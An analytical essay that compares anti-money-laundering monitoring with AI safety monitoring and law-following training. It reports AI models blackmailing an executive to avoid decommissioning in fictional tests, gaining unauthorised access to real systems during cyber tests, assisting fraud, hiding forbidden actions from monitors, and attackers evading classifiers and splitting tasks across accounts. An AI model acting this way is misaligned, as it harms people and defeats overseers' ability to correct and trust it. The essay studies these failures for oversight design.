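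A hard block suits a legal duty when the rule is clear, software can check it with reliable data in the time available, and a violation would be hard to reverse. A limit on the total an agent may send in a day meets all three conditions. Sanctions law is clear about whose money to freeze, but name-matching software could not determine within ten seconds whether a possible match was correct. A log or a soft warning is usually enough when a violation is easy to undo, such as moving an appointment by mistake.

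A hard block is a poor way to enforce the rule against structuring because three withdrawals of $8,000 may be innocent. The guardrail can instead hold the third booking while an employee reviews the customer's request and the agent's earlier steps. If the agent split the withdrawal without being asked, the employee can offer the customer a single withdrawal and file the currency report.

Escalation works only if employees can see the facts they need and have time to decide. Kaptein and colleagues warn that a reviewer given too much information under time pressure may approve cases without checking them, which is roughly what happened with the trader who received 711 warnings. A bank should therefore send people few cases, and show them the amount, the payee and the reason for the hold first.

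Approval before an action also does not protect against changes during it. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, tested controls on simulated robots. The controls stopped 96.2% of unauthorised actions, but when conditions changed after an action had started, the robots still continued unsafely in 22.2% of cases, compared with 100% without the controls. An agent sending a long series of payments needs a limit that can stop it partway, even if an employee approved the series.

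The bank must also decide what happens when the guardrail fails or no employee answers. Kaptein and colleagues recommend blocking by default wherever regulation requires a guarantee. This is probably right for large payments to new payees, because a customer can usually resend a blocked payment but may never recover money sent to a thief.

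## How the people being monitored adapt

People who know what a monitor looks for can change their behaviour to avoid it. Structuring is the best-documented case in banking. By the mid-1980s criminals were splitting large cash sums to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold, as Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer (2023), in *Searching for Smurfs*, recount. ("Smurfs" are the people a launderer recruits to make the smaller deposits.)

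### Trades just below a threshold

If people avoid a threshold, their transactions should pile up just below it, which economists call bunching. To measure bunching, researchers need records of transactions of every size, which banks rarely share. Cryptocurrency exchanges publish their trades, so the best available study concerns a threshold for these exchanges rather than the $10,000 cash rule.

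For *How strong are international standards in practice?*, Nershi (2025) collected data on trades from July to early September 2020. The Financial Action Task Force had recently told its members to require exchanges to check the identity of customers who traded at least 1,000 dollars or euros. Some countries adopted that threshold, some required checks on every customer, and others had not yet acted.

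Nershi counted the trades in each $10 band from $750 to $1,250 and fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the $100 just below the threshold. The curve estimates how many trades would fall in that range if nobody avoided the check, and any trades beyond that estimate are bunching. She repeated the test at $500 and $1,500, where no rule applied, to see whether people simply like amounts just under a round number.

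| Who the exchange had to check | Examples | Bunching below 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customers trading 1,000 or more | Japan, Estonia | Yes, except in trades of Ethereum for yen |
| Everyone | United States, Australia | No |
| Nobody | Turkey | No |

On the exchanges with a $1,000 threshold, trades showed little bunching at $500 and $1,500. After the British Virgin Islands introduced the threshold during the study, the share of trades just below $1,000 rose on its exchanges but not on unregulated ones. This is strong evidence that the rule caused the bunching below $1,000.

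The effect is probably smaller than Nershi's wording suggests. She reports that Coinmetro, an Estonian exchange, had nearly 59 times more trades below the threshold than expected. But her formula divides the surplus by the expected number of trades in a single 10-euro band, and the range has ten bands. Across the whole range, Coinmetro had almost seven times the expected number. For groups of exchanges, she reports two to eight times more trades than expected, which by the same calculation would mean surpluses of roughly 20% to 80%.

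Bunching also doesn't show how many of these customers were criminals. The check was free and customers had to complete it only once, so those who avoided it probably had a reason other than cost or effort. They weren't necessarily hiding a crime, though, because some honest people dislike giving an exchange their identity documents.

### Adding up deposits and outlawing evasion

In response to structured cash deposits, the US Congress made structuring a crime in 1986, and in 1987 the Treasury required banks to add up related cash transactions over each business day. This rule counters deposits split among three branches in one afternoon, but people can avoid it by waiting until the next day to make another deposit.

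It also requires banks to find out who brought the cash. The GAO found that some banks record that person's identity for every transaction, others start at an amount such as $500, and three large banks do so only above $10,000. One bank that starts at $500 said it often collects information it doesn't need. Another large bank had seen currency reports with more than 750 parties. Some investigators told the GAO that such large reports can combine unrelated transactions and obscure the money trail.

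The criminal law also covers deposits made on different days. Under the definition in the FFIEC manual, a transaction of any amount can be structuring if its purpose is to evade the report. To prove that purpose, the government must show that the person knew banks report cash above $10,000 and meant to prevent a report. In 1994 the Supreme Court ruled that the government also had to prove the person knew structuring was illegal. Congress then ended that requirement by removing the word "willfully" from the statute.

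According to the IRS, the US tax authority, the government may seize structured money even if it came from a lawful source. *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), by TIGTA, the Treasury inspectorate that audits the IRS, examined how the IRS used this power. It took a random sample of investigations from fiscal years 2012 to 2014 in which the IRS had seized property, mainly for structuring, through civil forfeiture, which does not require a conviction. The documents were good enough to classify 278 cases.

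| What the inspectors found | Cases |
| --- | --- |
| Money from crime, or used in another crime | 26 |
| No such evidence, but a tax violation | 21 |
| No evidence of either | 231 |

The money appeared to be lawful in 252 of the 278 cases (91%). Most of it belonged to businesses that handle cash, such as restaurants and petrol stations. The government kept $17.1 million in the 231 cases where the inspectors found no other offence.

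Investigators relied mainly on the pattern of transactions and usually interviewed the owner only after seizing the money. In 54 cases the owner gave a realistic explanation, but in 43 of these the inspectors found no evidence that investigators had considered it. Other participating agencies could request up to 80% of the forfeited money, which may have made quick seizures more attractive.

The 91% isn't a reliable estimate of how many people who structure deposits are otherwise honest. The sample included only cases in which structuring was the main ground for seizure, and investigators who found drug dealing may often have used other grounds. The inspectors also counted money as lawful if they found no evidence that it wasn't. Even so, in most of the sampled cases, investigators had used a law meant to catch criminals to seize money from people with no other known offence.

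The IRS largely stopped these seizures in October 2014. Investigations with civil seizures for structuring fell from 171 in fiscal 2014 to 22 in 2015. The IRS later sent about 1,861 letters to owners who might be able to reclaim their money.

Inflation makes such mistakes more likely. The GAO calculated that the 1972 threshold, adjusted for inflation, would have been about $72,880 in 2023. A $9,900 cash deposit was very large in 1972, but it may now be an ordinary week's takings for a café.

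### Vague duties and secret thresholds

The duty to report suspicion has no fixed threshold for launderers to stay below, but this also leaves innocent customers unsure which behaviour will get them into trouble. The University of Maryland's *Banks Efforts to Curb Money Laundering Fail Abysmally Says UMD Criminologist* describes banks that freeze customers' assets without explanation. One woman fought her bank for a year while her credit rating fell, before her lawyer found that she was a victim of identity theft.

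Launderers can respond to a vague duty by making their deposits look ordinary. According to *What Happens When You Can No Longer Commingle Your Dirty Cash* (2024), banks are good at detecting structured deposits, and structuring is tedious, so criminals often mix their cash with the takings of a restaurant or concert venue instead. A launderer who owns a busy café could deposit $15,000 and let the bank file its currency report. The report would be accurate but would not distinguish her from an honest café owner.

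Banks also keep their own alert thresholds confidential, but these are not always hard to guess, since the FFIEC manual prints typical values and some firms never change their software's defaults. Jensen and colleagues tested whether launderers had learned two thresholds at Spar Nord, a Danish bank with about 440,000 clients, where Jensen worked. They applied a method much like Nershi's to about 300,000 transactions, nearly all from 2019, and found no evidence of bunching below either threshold. The bank later retired one of the thresholds, and transactions from the month before its removal did not differ detectably from those in the same period a year later.

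This is reassuring, but the test could miss a small amount of structuring. In simulations it found structuring whenever launderers had split 0.5% of transactions, but at 0.1% it missed about 50 split transactions among 50,000. The test also relies on launderers staying close to the threshold to limit the number of deposits, so it could miss a cautious launderer who stays far below it.

A secret threshold is useful only while it stays secret, and the bank may keep trusting it after someone leaks it. Customers also can't object to a threshold they have never seen, even if it flags far too many of them.

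### Adaptation inside the bank

Jensen and colleagues cite several cases of bank employees who helped criminals launder money, including a personal banker at Wells Fargo who pleaded guilty. An employee who knows the scenarios could tell a customer how much to deposit, or write an innocent explanation in the file that an analyst will read.

A bank's management can also relax its standards. In *Dirty Money*, Gao, Pacelli and colleagues argue that banks under pressure to increase profits report less strictly, and that criminals notice and move to them. This can produce more reports overall. Suppose a strict bank has 100 criminal customers and reports 80 of them, while a lax bank has attracted 200 and reports half. The lax bank files more reports (100 compared with 80) but also leaves more criminals unreported (100 compared with 20).

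The researchers used FinCEN's county-level counts of banks' money-laundering SARs, which do not show which bank filed each report. They therefore estimated the profitability and capital (the financial cushion that absorbs losses) of each county's banks by weighting each bank's figures by its share of local deposits. They then compared changes in reporting between counties in the same state over the same period.

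Counties whose banks had lower profits, less capital or more competition produced more reports. A one-standard-deviation rise in the banks' ratio of capital to assets went with about 4% fewer reports. A one-standard-deviation rise in the concentration of the local banking market, which means less competition, went with roughly 11% to 16% fewer.

A weak local economy could explain both low profits and more crime. To rule this out, Gao and colleagues used the shale gas boom, which brought unexpected money to banks in gas-producing areas and benefited their branches in other states. A gas boom in another state is unlikely to affect how many launderers live in a county, so a change in that county's reports probably comes from its banks. Reports fell in counties whose banks had gained more from shale.

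This is good evidence that a bank's finances affect the number of reports. The evidence that the banks became lax is weaker, because the researchers could not observe laxity and inferred it from a statistical model. Banks under pressure might instead have filed extra defensive reports. Gao and colleagues reply that more reports predicted later penalties for money-laundering violations, which they would not expect if the extra reports were only defensive. But investigations can begin long before a penalty, and a bank that knows it is under investigation has a strong reason to file more.

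AI developers could face the same pressure. A company that is losing customers might loosen its classifiers, which would give people who want to misuse a model a reason to switch to its model. Its refusal rate might not show the change, because a lax company with many more people attempting misuse could have the same rate as a strict one.

### Forbidden tasks in harmless pieces

Developers' own reports show that people who misuse AI systems adapt too. Anthropic (2025) wrote that criminals continually look for ways around its safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that a method for running largely autonomous cyberattacks, which the company first described in November 2025, had spread to every class of attacker it investigated.

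The closest counterpart to structuring is unauthorised distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a competitor's model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is an average of roughly 700 exchanges per account, which an ordinary heavy user could reach.

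A single request might look like a normal request for careful data analysis. The purpose became clear only when tens of thousands of similar requests arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts. One network that resold access ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixed this traffic with other customers' requests, and replaced accounts when Anthropic banned them.

Anthropic is the injured party and uses the case to argue for export controls on chips, so its account of who was responsible deserves some caution. Threat reports cover only the operations a developer caught, and Anthropic selects its most notable cases. The reports show that people split forbidden tasks across requests and accounts, but not how often they do it or how many succeed.

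### Judging accounts over time

A developer can respond much as the Treasury did, by adding up activity that looks harmless in small pieces. Its monitor can keep a record for each account and link accounts that seem to have the same operator. Anthropic noticed that DeepSeek's accounts had identical patterns of use, coordinated timing and shared payment methods, and it has built tools to detect such coordination. In a separate study of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic summarised each account's activity before analysing it.

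The developer has to choose how far back the monitor looks. If it adds up only one day's requests, a user can avoid detection by spreading a task over a week. A longer period would catch this, but it requires the developer to keep more data about every user, including the great majority who have done nothing wrong. The developer could store short summaries instead of whole conversations, but a summary may leave out a detail needed to recognize the pattern later.

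Linking accounts can also reveal who uses them. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers through request metadata (the technical details that accompany a message), and matched metadata from Moonshot's accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. The same method could identify a dissident who had opened an anonymous account for safety.

Linking accounts by mistake is another danger. Thirty students who send nearly identical questions from accounts that their school pays for might look coordinated. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities, so a mistake could follow a user from one service to another. A developer can reduce these risks by linking accounts under random identifiers and letting staff see names only once there is strong evidence of misuse, but it would still hold data that a court could demand or a thief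 could steal.

### Published rules and cheap testing

People can argue about a published rule. Because the $10,000 threshold is public, the GAO could calculate that adjusting it for inflation would have cut the number of currency reports filed each year since 2014 by at least 90%, and Congress can debate whether to make that adjustment. Outsiders can't make a similar calculation for Spar Nord's thresholds.

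A sensible compromise is to publish the rules but keep the detection settings secret, and let an independent auditor inspect those settings. AI users need to know which uses can get them banned and how to appeal, but not how many similar requests trigger a review.

Some controls are hard to avoid even when everybody knows about them. Nershi found no bunching below $1,000 at exchanges that had to check every customer, because customers there had no threshold to avoid. Random checks can work similarly and cost less. If a bank announced that it would review a random 5% of cash deposits below $10,000, a launderer who split his money into 20 deposits would face a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of at least one review, and splitting it further would increase that chance. An AI developer could also review random conversations, but this would intrude more on users' privacy.

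Secrecy protects a bank's thresholds much better than an AI classifier's. To discover a threshold, a launderer has to risk money at a bank that knows his identity, and the bank must not tell him whether it has reported him. An AI user sees a refusal at once and can reword the request and try again within seconds, and a program can do this thousands of times. Opening new accounts is also cheaper than recruiting new smurfs (people who make small deposits for a launderer), any of whom might go to the police.

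Attackers can automate this process. Anthropic describes a group, which it links to Russian espionage, whose AI agents tested its malware against security products and reworked it until the products no longer detected it. The agents were evading other companies' products, not Claude's safeguards, but attackers could use the same approach against any classifier that returns an immediate result.

Developers can make testing slower and harder for attackers by limiting the number of attempts, delaying bans so that users cannot tell which request caused them, or verifying identities more strictly. Anthropic has tightened verification for the educational, security research and startup programmes that operators of fraudulent accounts exploited most. Failed attempts can also leave records that help the developer improve its classifiers, but not when attackers test their own copies of an open-weight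 model in private. The model may also adapt if its developer uses a monitor's verdicts to train it.

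## Putting compliance into the training objective

Unlike a launderer, an AI model can end up staying below a threshold without having worked out where it is. If its developer rewards it whenever a monitor raises no alert, training makes every kind of unflagged behaviour more common, including violations the monitor cannot detect. But training can also make a model less inclined to break a rule, even where nobody checks, which no monitor can do.

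### Law-following AI

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that developers should build AI agents to refuse illegal orders and to avoid illegal means of carrying out lawful ones. The agent would still be loyal to its principal, the person or organisation it works for, but only within the law. The bank's agent would decline to split a $24,000 withdrawal for a customer who wanted to avoid a report, and it wouldn't split the withdrawal on its own initiative to save her time.

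They contrast this with an "AI henchman", an agent that cares about the law only because breaking it could get its principal into trouble. A henchman may obey most laws, just as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped by the police. A bank therefore can't always tell from ordinary behaviour which kind of agent it has. Neither kind would split a withdrawal if a guardrail added up the bookings, but they would behave differently where the monitoring had a gap, as TD Bank's did for domestic transfers.

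Under the proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues, the agent would have to follow core parts of criminal and constitutional law and the basic rules on harming others, but not necessarily every minor regulation. It could also sometimes take an action that it judged might be illegal. They want the agent to have a general disposition to obey the law instead of a fixed list of coded rules, because language models can read statutes and look up cases. Earlier writers often assumed that programmers would have to translate a few laws into code, because computers could not apply open-textured words.

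A developer could train an agent to follow moral principles instead, but people disagree about which ones. In early 2024, Google's Gemini generated images of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943 after the company tried to make its images more diverse, and critics accused AI companies of imposing their employees' politics. O'Keefe and colleagues consider law a more legitimate constraint because elected legislatures make it. Lawyers also largely agree on where to find the law, it is usually worded more clearly than moral maxims, and courts can settle disputes about what it means.

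Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, accepts much of the legal side of O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal. Spanish authorities can already fine an investment fund in its own name, although the fund is not a legal person, so a legislature could give AI agents duties without giving them rights. Her main objection, a technical one, is that O'Keefe and colleagues don't explain why training a model to obey the law would be easier than training it to hold good values, and that current methods can't guarantee either.

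She is right that legitimacy does not make a constraint easier to train. But law has one practical advantage, because test cases have answers wherever the law is settled. Graders can agree that splitting a withdrawal to avoid a report is illegal, while they may never agree on whether it is wrong for a café owner to keep her honest savings private.

### Agents with government power

O'Keefe and colleagues think the case for building in legal compliance is strongest for AI agents that exercise government power. Prosecutors can charge an official who breaks the law, and victims can often sue, but neither threat affects an AI agent. In one of their examples, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to withhold a prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden under federal law, and the state will probably pay. If an AI agent running the prison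 did the same thing, the prisoner could not sue it, because the statute covers only a "person". He would have nobody else to sue, because the state is immune in the example and the agent deceived the medical staff.

Someone trying to become a dictator needs the cooperation of soldiers, police and civil servants, and some of them may refuse. AI agents that carried out any order would remove this obstacle. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore suggest that government agencies should have to show that an agent follows the law before deploying it in a sensitive role.

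They leave open who would decide what the law means. A US president can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch. If an agent accepts every such interpretation, the president can get it to break the law by issuing a false one. If it can reject some, software can overrule an elected official on a legal question. This may be the hardest problem for using agents in government, because officials who abuse their power often have a legal opinion that defends them.

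The case is less clear for private companies, which courts can already hold liable for harm. In *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) report that some participants thought adapted liability rules would give companies enough reason to control their AI agents. Others doubted this because insurers would pay many of the claims, and insurance does not seem to have made companies improve their cybersecurity. Few disputed that liability would deter AI government agents less than human ones.

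### Which reading of the law, and how strictly

An agent can only follow a law that it understands. According to the workshop report, GPT-3.5's best grade in a set of law school exams in 2022 was a B, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025. Both models are now old, and knowledge of legal texts is probably no longer the main limit. But in an exam, students know that there is a legal question and are given the facts. An agent booking a withdrawal has to notice the question without being prompted, and leading models still made many errors of judgement on money-laundering alerts in 2026. The agent could consult a lawyer in hard cases, but it would be of little use if it had to do so at every step.

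The agent also needs a way to choose between readings of a rule. The wording of the cash rule, for example, allows a broader way of adding up deposits than FinCEN's guidance. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having the agent predict what a court would decide. The agent would have to ignore some ways of influencing the result, such as bribing the judge, hiding evidence or obtaining a pardon. Predicting court decisions also helps little with rules that bind the government but seldom reach a court.

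Hernandez Delgado sees problems with training an agent to follow either the letter or the spirit of the law. An agent that follows the letter may find actions that satisfy the wording but defeat the law's purpose. She describes this as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. An agent that follows the spirit has to judge what the law is for, which brings back the moral disagreements that law was supposed to avoid. This second objection seems overstated. FinCEN published its reasons for requiring suspicion reports, and an agent that relied on them would have far less freedom than one choosing its own values. The objection applies better to laws that were compromises between groups with different aims.

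Even a correct reading of the law can do harm if every agent enforces it every time. People often resent perfect enforcement of laws they support, such as speed limits. O'Keefe and colleagues' workshop report warns that automatic compliance could give force to rules that authorities rarely enforce and that legislators never meant to apply so strictly. Some disobedience may also be necessary for the law to change.

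Allowing an agent to take some legal risk answers part of this objection, but someone then has to decide how much. Suppose an agent refuses any request that it considers at least 10% likely to be illegal. If its estimates are accurate, nine out of ten requests at that threshold will be lawful. The customers it refused would include people like the restaurant owners whose lawful money the IRS seized for structuring. A refusal would harm them much less than a seizure, and they could still go to a teller if the bank has one.

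The errors may also affect some groups more than others. If a model learned in training that men commit more violent crimes, it might refuse a man's request and grant the same request from a woman. That could itself be illegal, even if nobody had told the model to consider sex.

### From a written rule to a trained model

The first widely used chatbots learned rules indirectly, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compared pairs of replies, and a second model, called a reward model or preference model, learned to predict which reply they would prefer. The developer then trained the chatbot to produce replies that this second model scored highly. Legal rules affected training only through the instructions given to the raters, so the developer had to collect new comparisons when a rule changed.

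Rule-based rewards, which OpenAI described in 2024, put the rule into the score more directly. The developer first breaks it into statements that are either true or false of a reply. Another language model checks each draft against these statements, and the developer adds the result to the ordinary score for helpfulness:

total reward = helpfulness + *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *wₙpₙ*

Here *pᵢ* is 1 if statement *i* is true of the reply and 0 otherwise, and *wᵢ* is the statement's weight. Suppose a customer asks for $24,000 in cash as quickly as possible. The rewards might be as follows, using invented numbers.

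| Reply | Helpfulness | Splits the withdrawal (−4) | Explains the report (+1) | Accuses the customer (−2) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Books three withdrawals of $8,000 | 2.0 | Yes | No | No | −2.0 |
| Refuses and mentions structuring laws | 0.2 | No | No | Yes | −1.8 |
| Offers one withdrawal and explains the form | 1.5 | No | Yes | No | 2.5 |

Training makes the third reply more likely. The developer can change the rule by editing a statement or a weight and retraining. But the reward covers only what the statements mention. If no statement covers withdrawals from two accounts owned by the same customer, the model can split the money between the accounts without lowering its reward.

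OpenAI's deliberative alignment, also from 2024, trains a model to reason over the policy itself. The developer gives a model the policy text and a request, and the model writes out its reasoning and a reply. A judge model that also has the policy picks the good examples. The developer then deletes the policy from the prompts and trains the model on what remains, so that it learns to recall the relevant rule when the prompt doesn't include it. In a later round of reinforcement learning, the judge is given only the reply to score. OpenAI withheld the reasoning so that training would not teach the model to write reasoning that earns a high score.

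Training on documents comes earlier, before the developer trains the new model on conversations to act as an assistant. A language model writes thousands of texts that discuss the rule and its reasons, such as articles, memos and stories. The developer then trains the new model to predict these texts, much as it learned from books and web pages. Anthropic's researchers call this synthetic document fine-tuning.

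These documents can change what the model learns from later examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models trained on identical conversations could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had trained on beforehand. This matters for law-following AI because a model can refuse to split withdrawals for more than one reason. Examples of that refusal may produce a henchman if the documents explain that splitting could get the bank fined. The same examples may instead produce an agent that refuses even when a fine is unlikely, if the documents explain that the law forbids splitting and why cash reports exist.

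### Advice that carried over to conduct

The best evidence on whether such training carries over to new situations comes from Anthropic. Older Claude models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional tests. In one, an agent reads a company's emails and learns that an executive who is about to decommission the agent is having an affair. The agent can blackmail him or accept the decision. Other tests gave the agent a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

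In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of invented situations with the same structure as these tests. They used a language model to keep only the examples in which the agent behaved properly. Training on these examples had surprisingly little effect. They then generated replies under extra instructions that encouraged the model to discuss its values, and deleted the instructions before training. Training on these replies worked much better.

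They also tried a very different set of examples in which a user faces the dilemma and asks for advice. The user might be able to reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the model gives a thoughtful answer in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. The table gives the average rate of misconduct in the three tests. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

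| Training examples | Tokens | Misconduct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Test-like situations, filtered for good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like situations, with reasoning about values | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without a final rewrite | 3 million | 19% |

In the final rewrite, Claude revised each answer using the relevant part of the constitution. Without this step, the advice had almost no effect. The quality of the explanations therefore mattered much more than their number.

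The models trained on test-like situations did not improve on a separate automated audit covering many other kinds of misconduct. The model trained on advice did best on the audit's overall measure. A similar difference appeared in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on test-like situations and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

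In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In experiments with a smaller model, the benefit of training on documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. The documents also taught the constitution's contents better than the same material rewritten as questions and answers.

Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story was not named Claude, apparently because its safety training was partly tied to the name Claude. Companies often rename the models they rent, so a bank should test the model under the name its customers will see.

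Training that improves a model's ethical judgement may do much less for technical duties such as the rule against structuring. Blackmail and framing people are plainly wrong as well as illegal, but most people would have to look up why it is illegal to split up deposits of their own honest savings to avoid a bank report. Kutasov and colleagues did not test technical duties. A developer could adapt their method by writing conversations in which a café owner asks whether she may keep her deposits under $10,000, and the model explains the law and the reasons for it.

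Other research is mixed. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents searched for training methods that would improve a model's scores on several safety benchmarks at once. Across ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery, the best methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not used and in separate audits. Training towards a test can therefore produce real improvement, perhaps more easily when several different tests have to improve together. But in December 2026, seven months after Anthropic published the most encouraging results, the company's team that studies the inner workings of its models wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team found that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour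 only in narrow contexts.

### Agents under pressure

Most published tests of agents under pressure measure misconduct that happens to be illegal, and few measure obedience to the law itself. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 0% misconduct rate on the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests, but Kutasov and colleagues caution that this does not rule out harmful conduct in other scenarios.

Events in 2026 showed that the caution was justified. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside company had misconfigured the test environment, leaving the models connected to the internet. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately provided internet access, Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions online. The testers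 had switched off the models' cyber safeguards in all these cases, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often customers would see such behaviour, but they show how the models acted when a task pushed them towards it and nothing blocked them. Anthropic blamed its own security practices, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

Law-following AI is supposed to prevent that second fault, because the model used unlawful means to carry out a lawful order. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists case studies in which frontier models from several developers assisted fraud, among other misconduct, so the fault is not limited to one company's models or to hacking. These case studies show that such misconduct can happen, but not how often. Lindsey adds that AI systems have tried to cover up forbidden actions, and that newer models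 can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that read only text may miss more.

Hernandez Delgado proposes a benchmark that would measure how well agents understand legal duties and whether they abandon those duties when the context changes. A useful version would separate law-following agents from henchmen. Testers could give an agent the $24,000 withdrawal many times, sometimes saying that the bank checks every booking and sometimes that it checks none. They could also vary the size of the possible fine. A henchman would split the money more often when detection was unlikely or the fine was small. Testers could also run the task in an invented country without a structuring law, to learn whether the agent was responding to the law or avoiding anything that looked suspicious.

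### Training on what analysts decided

A developer needs examples of right and wrong conduct, just as a bank training a model to rank alerts needs examples of crime. But the bank usually has only its own past decisions. Feedzai, for example, trained and tested its models on what a bank had reported.

Suppose a bank's past alerts included 100 launderers, and analysts reported 60 of them along with 240 innocent customers. A model that copied the analysts perfectly would score 100% against the bank's records, but it would miss the other 40 launderers and flag the same 240 innocent customers. If analysts had reported market traders readily and given company directors the benefit of the doubt, the model would do the same. If the bank had filed reports defensively, the model would learn to do that too.

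The error can grow when the bank acts on the scores. If it automatically closes low-scoring alerts, they enter the next model's training data as innocent without an analyst having looked at them. The bank can slow this down by sending a random sample of low-scoring alerts to analysts who cannot see the score. These labels are still analysts' opinions, but they don't come from the model. Convictions would be better evidence, but they are rare and arrive years later.

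Kutasov and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they used a preference model to choose training examples, which worked worse than a simple filter. They think the preference model, like Claude at the time, had a poor sense of proper conduct in such situations. An agent trained on ratings learns what raters approve of. Raters can check a daily cash total, but on a question such as whether two companies operate independently, they may approve a fluent explanation that a regulator would reject.

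### When banks supplied their own risk estimates

A label can also change because somebody benefits from the change. Banks must hold capital against their loans to absorb losses. Under the international rules of 1988, loans in the same broad category needed the same capital, however risky each one was. The Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, let a bank calculate the requirement from its own estimates of how likely each borrower was to default, once a supervisor had approved its models. A lower estimate then reduced the capital the bank had to hold.

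Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied what this did to the estimates, using the German central bank's records of loans of at least €1.5 million. Of 1,603 banks, 45 chose to use their own models. These banks were mostly large and made about half of the loans. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years each bank had some loans under the new rule and others under the old one. The banks estimated default risk for both sets of loans, but the estimates affected capital only under the new rule.

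This allowed a precise comparison between two banks lending to the same firm in the same year. Both estimated the chance that the firm would default within a year, which does not depend on the terms of either loan, but only one bank's estimate determined its capital requirement. Behn and colleagues found that the estimates used to set capital requirements were 22% to 29% lower than the others. For a typical borrower, that reduced the required capital by about 12.5% to 17.5%.

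Actual defaults showed that the lower estimates were wrong. With actual default rates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion (76%) more capital for these loans. The banks also charged higher interest on loans under the new rule than on their other loans, which suggests that they knew about the risk. Estimates were furthest below actual defaults where a low estimate saved the most capital, such as at banks with little to spare.

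Behn and colleagues found that default estimates for existing borrowers did not change significantly when their loans moved to the new rule. But estimates for loans made in the year after the reform fell further short of actual defaults than estimates for loans made the year before, by about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010. The researchers say their study is not about fraud, and a bank could get this result without falsifying anything, for instance by leaving a loan officer's doubts about a firm's managers out of the model. They compare the result to Goodhart's law and acknowledge other possible explanations, but the comparison within the same firm and year is strong evidence that attaching a reward to the estimate made it less accurate.

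The understatement was smaller for the roughly 0.1% of firms that had a public credit rating. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks were more careful with these firms because a supervisor could compare their estimates with the rating. With so few firms, this is weak evidence, but it fits the rest of the study.

### Keeping some checks out of training

A compliance check can lose its value when used in training, much as the banks' estimates did under the capital rule. Suppose a model breaks the structuring rule in 100 of 1,000 test runs, and a monitor catches 90 of these violations. The developer then trains the model until the monitor catches none. If training eliminates all 90, 10 violations remain. If it eliminates 70 and turns the other 20 into forms the monitor misses, 30 remain. The model has improved a great deal in both cases, but the developer can no longer use the monitor to measure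 by how much, because it detects none of the remaining violations.

The developer should still act on the violations it finds. Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training sensible for a narrow fault, such as one known trick for getting past a safeguard. They avoid it when a test represents a much broader problem, because training on the test would hide that problem without solving it. After Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, Anthropic kept situations modelled on the blackmail test out of its production training and used the test to judge whether the effects of other training carried over to it.

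A developer can therefore decide in advance which checks will supply rewards and training examples and which will only measure the result. The reserved checks need to differ in kind from the training checks, because a hundred new versions of the same withdrawal request would miss the same failures as the original. If the training checks examine the agent's replies, a reserved check could compare the booking system's records with the law. Monitors that read a model's internal activity, which Lindsey's team is developing, also need to be kept out of training, because a model rewarded for not triggering such a monitor may learn to avoid triggering it without behaving any better.

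A reserved check also becomes less reliable if the developer uses it to choose between models. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of an agent that all break a rule in 5% of cases, tests each on 100 cases and releases the one with the best score. There is about a 53% chance that at least one version will show no more than one violation by luck. The developer would then report a rate of 1% or less for an agent whose true rate is 5%. It can avoid this by testing the chosen version on new cases. A bank that rents the model can do the same with test cases that it never shares with the supplier.

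## Testing, tuning and supervising the monitor

A test on new cases shows how well a monitor works at the time of the test. The result goes out of date when the bank adds a payment service, when customers change how they use cash, or when a programmer changes a code, as happened at Commonwealth Bank. Banks therefore have to keep testing monitors already in use, and regulators have to decide how closely to check that they do.

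### Sampling below the threshold

Below-the-line testing estimates how many suspicious cases a scenario misses. The bank lowers the threshold for the test only, and analysts review a random sample of the extra cases as if they were alerts. Suppose a scenario raises an alert when a customer deposits $20,000 in cash within 15 days. Analysts might review 100 cases from each of three bands below $20,000.

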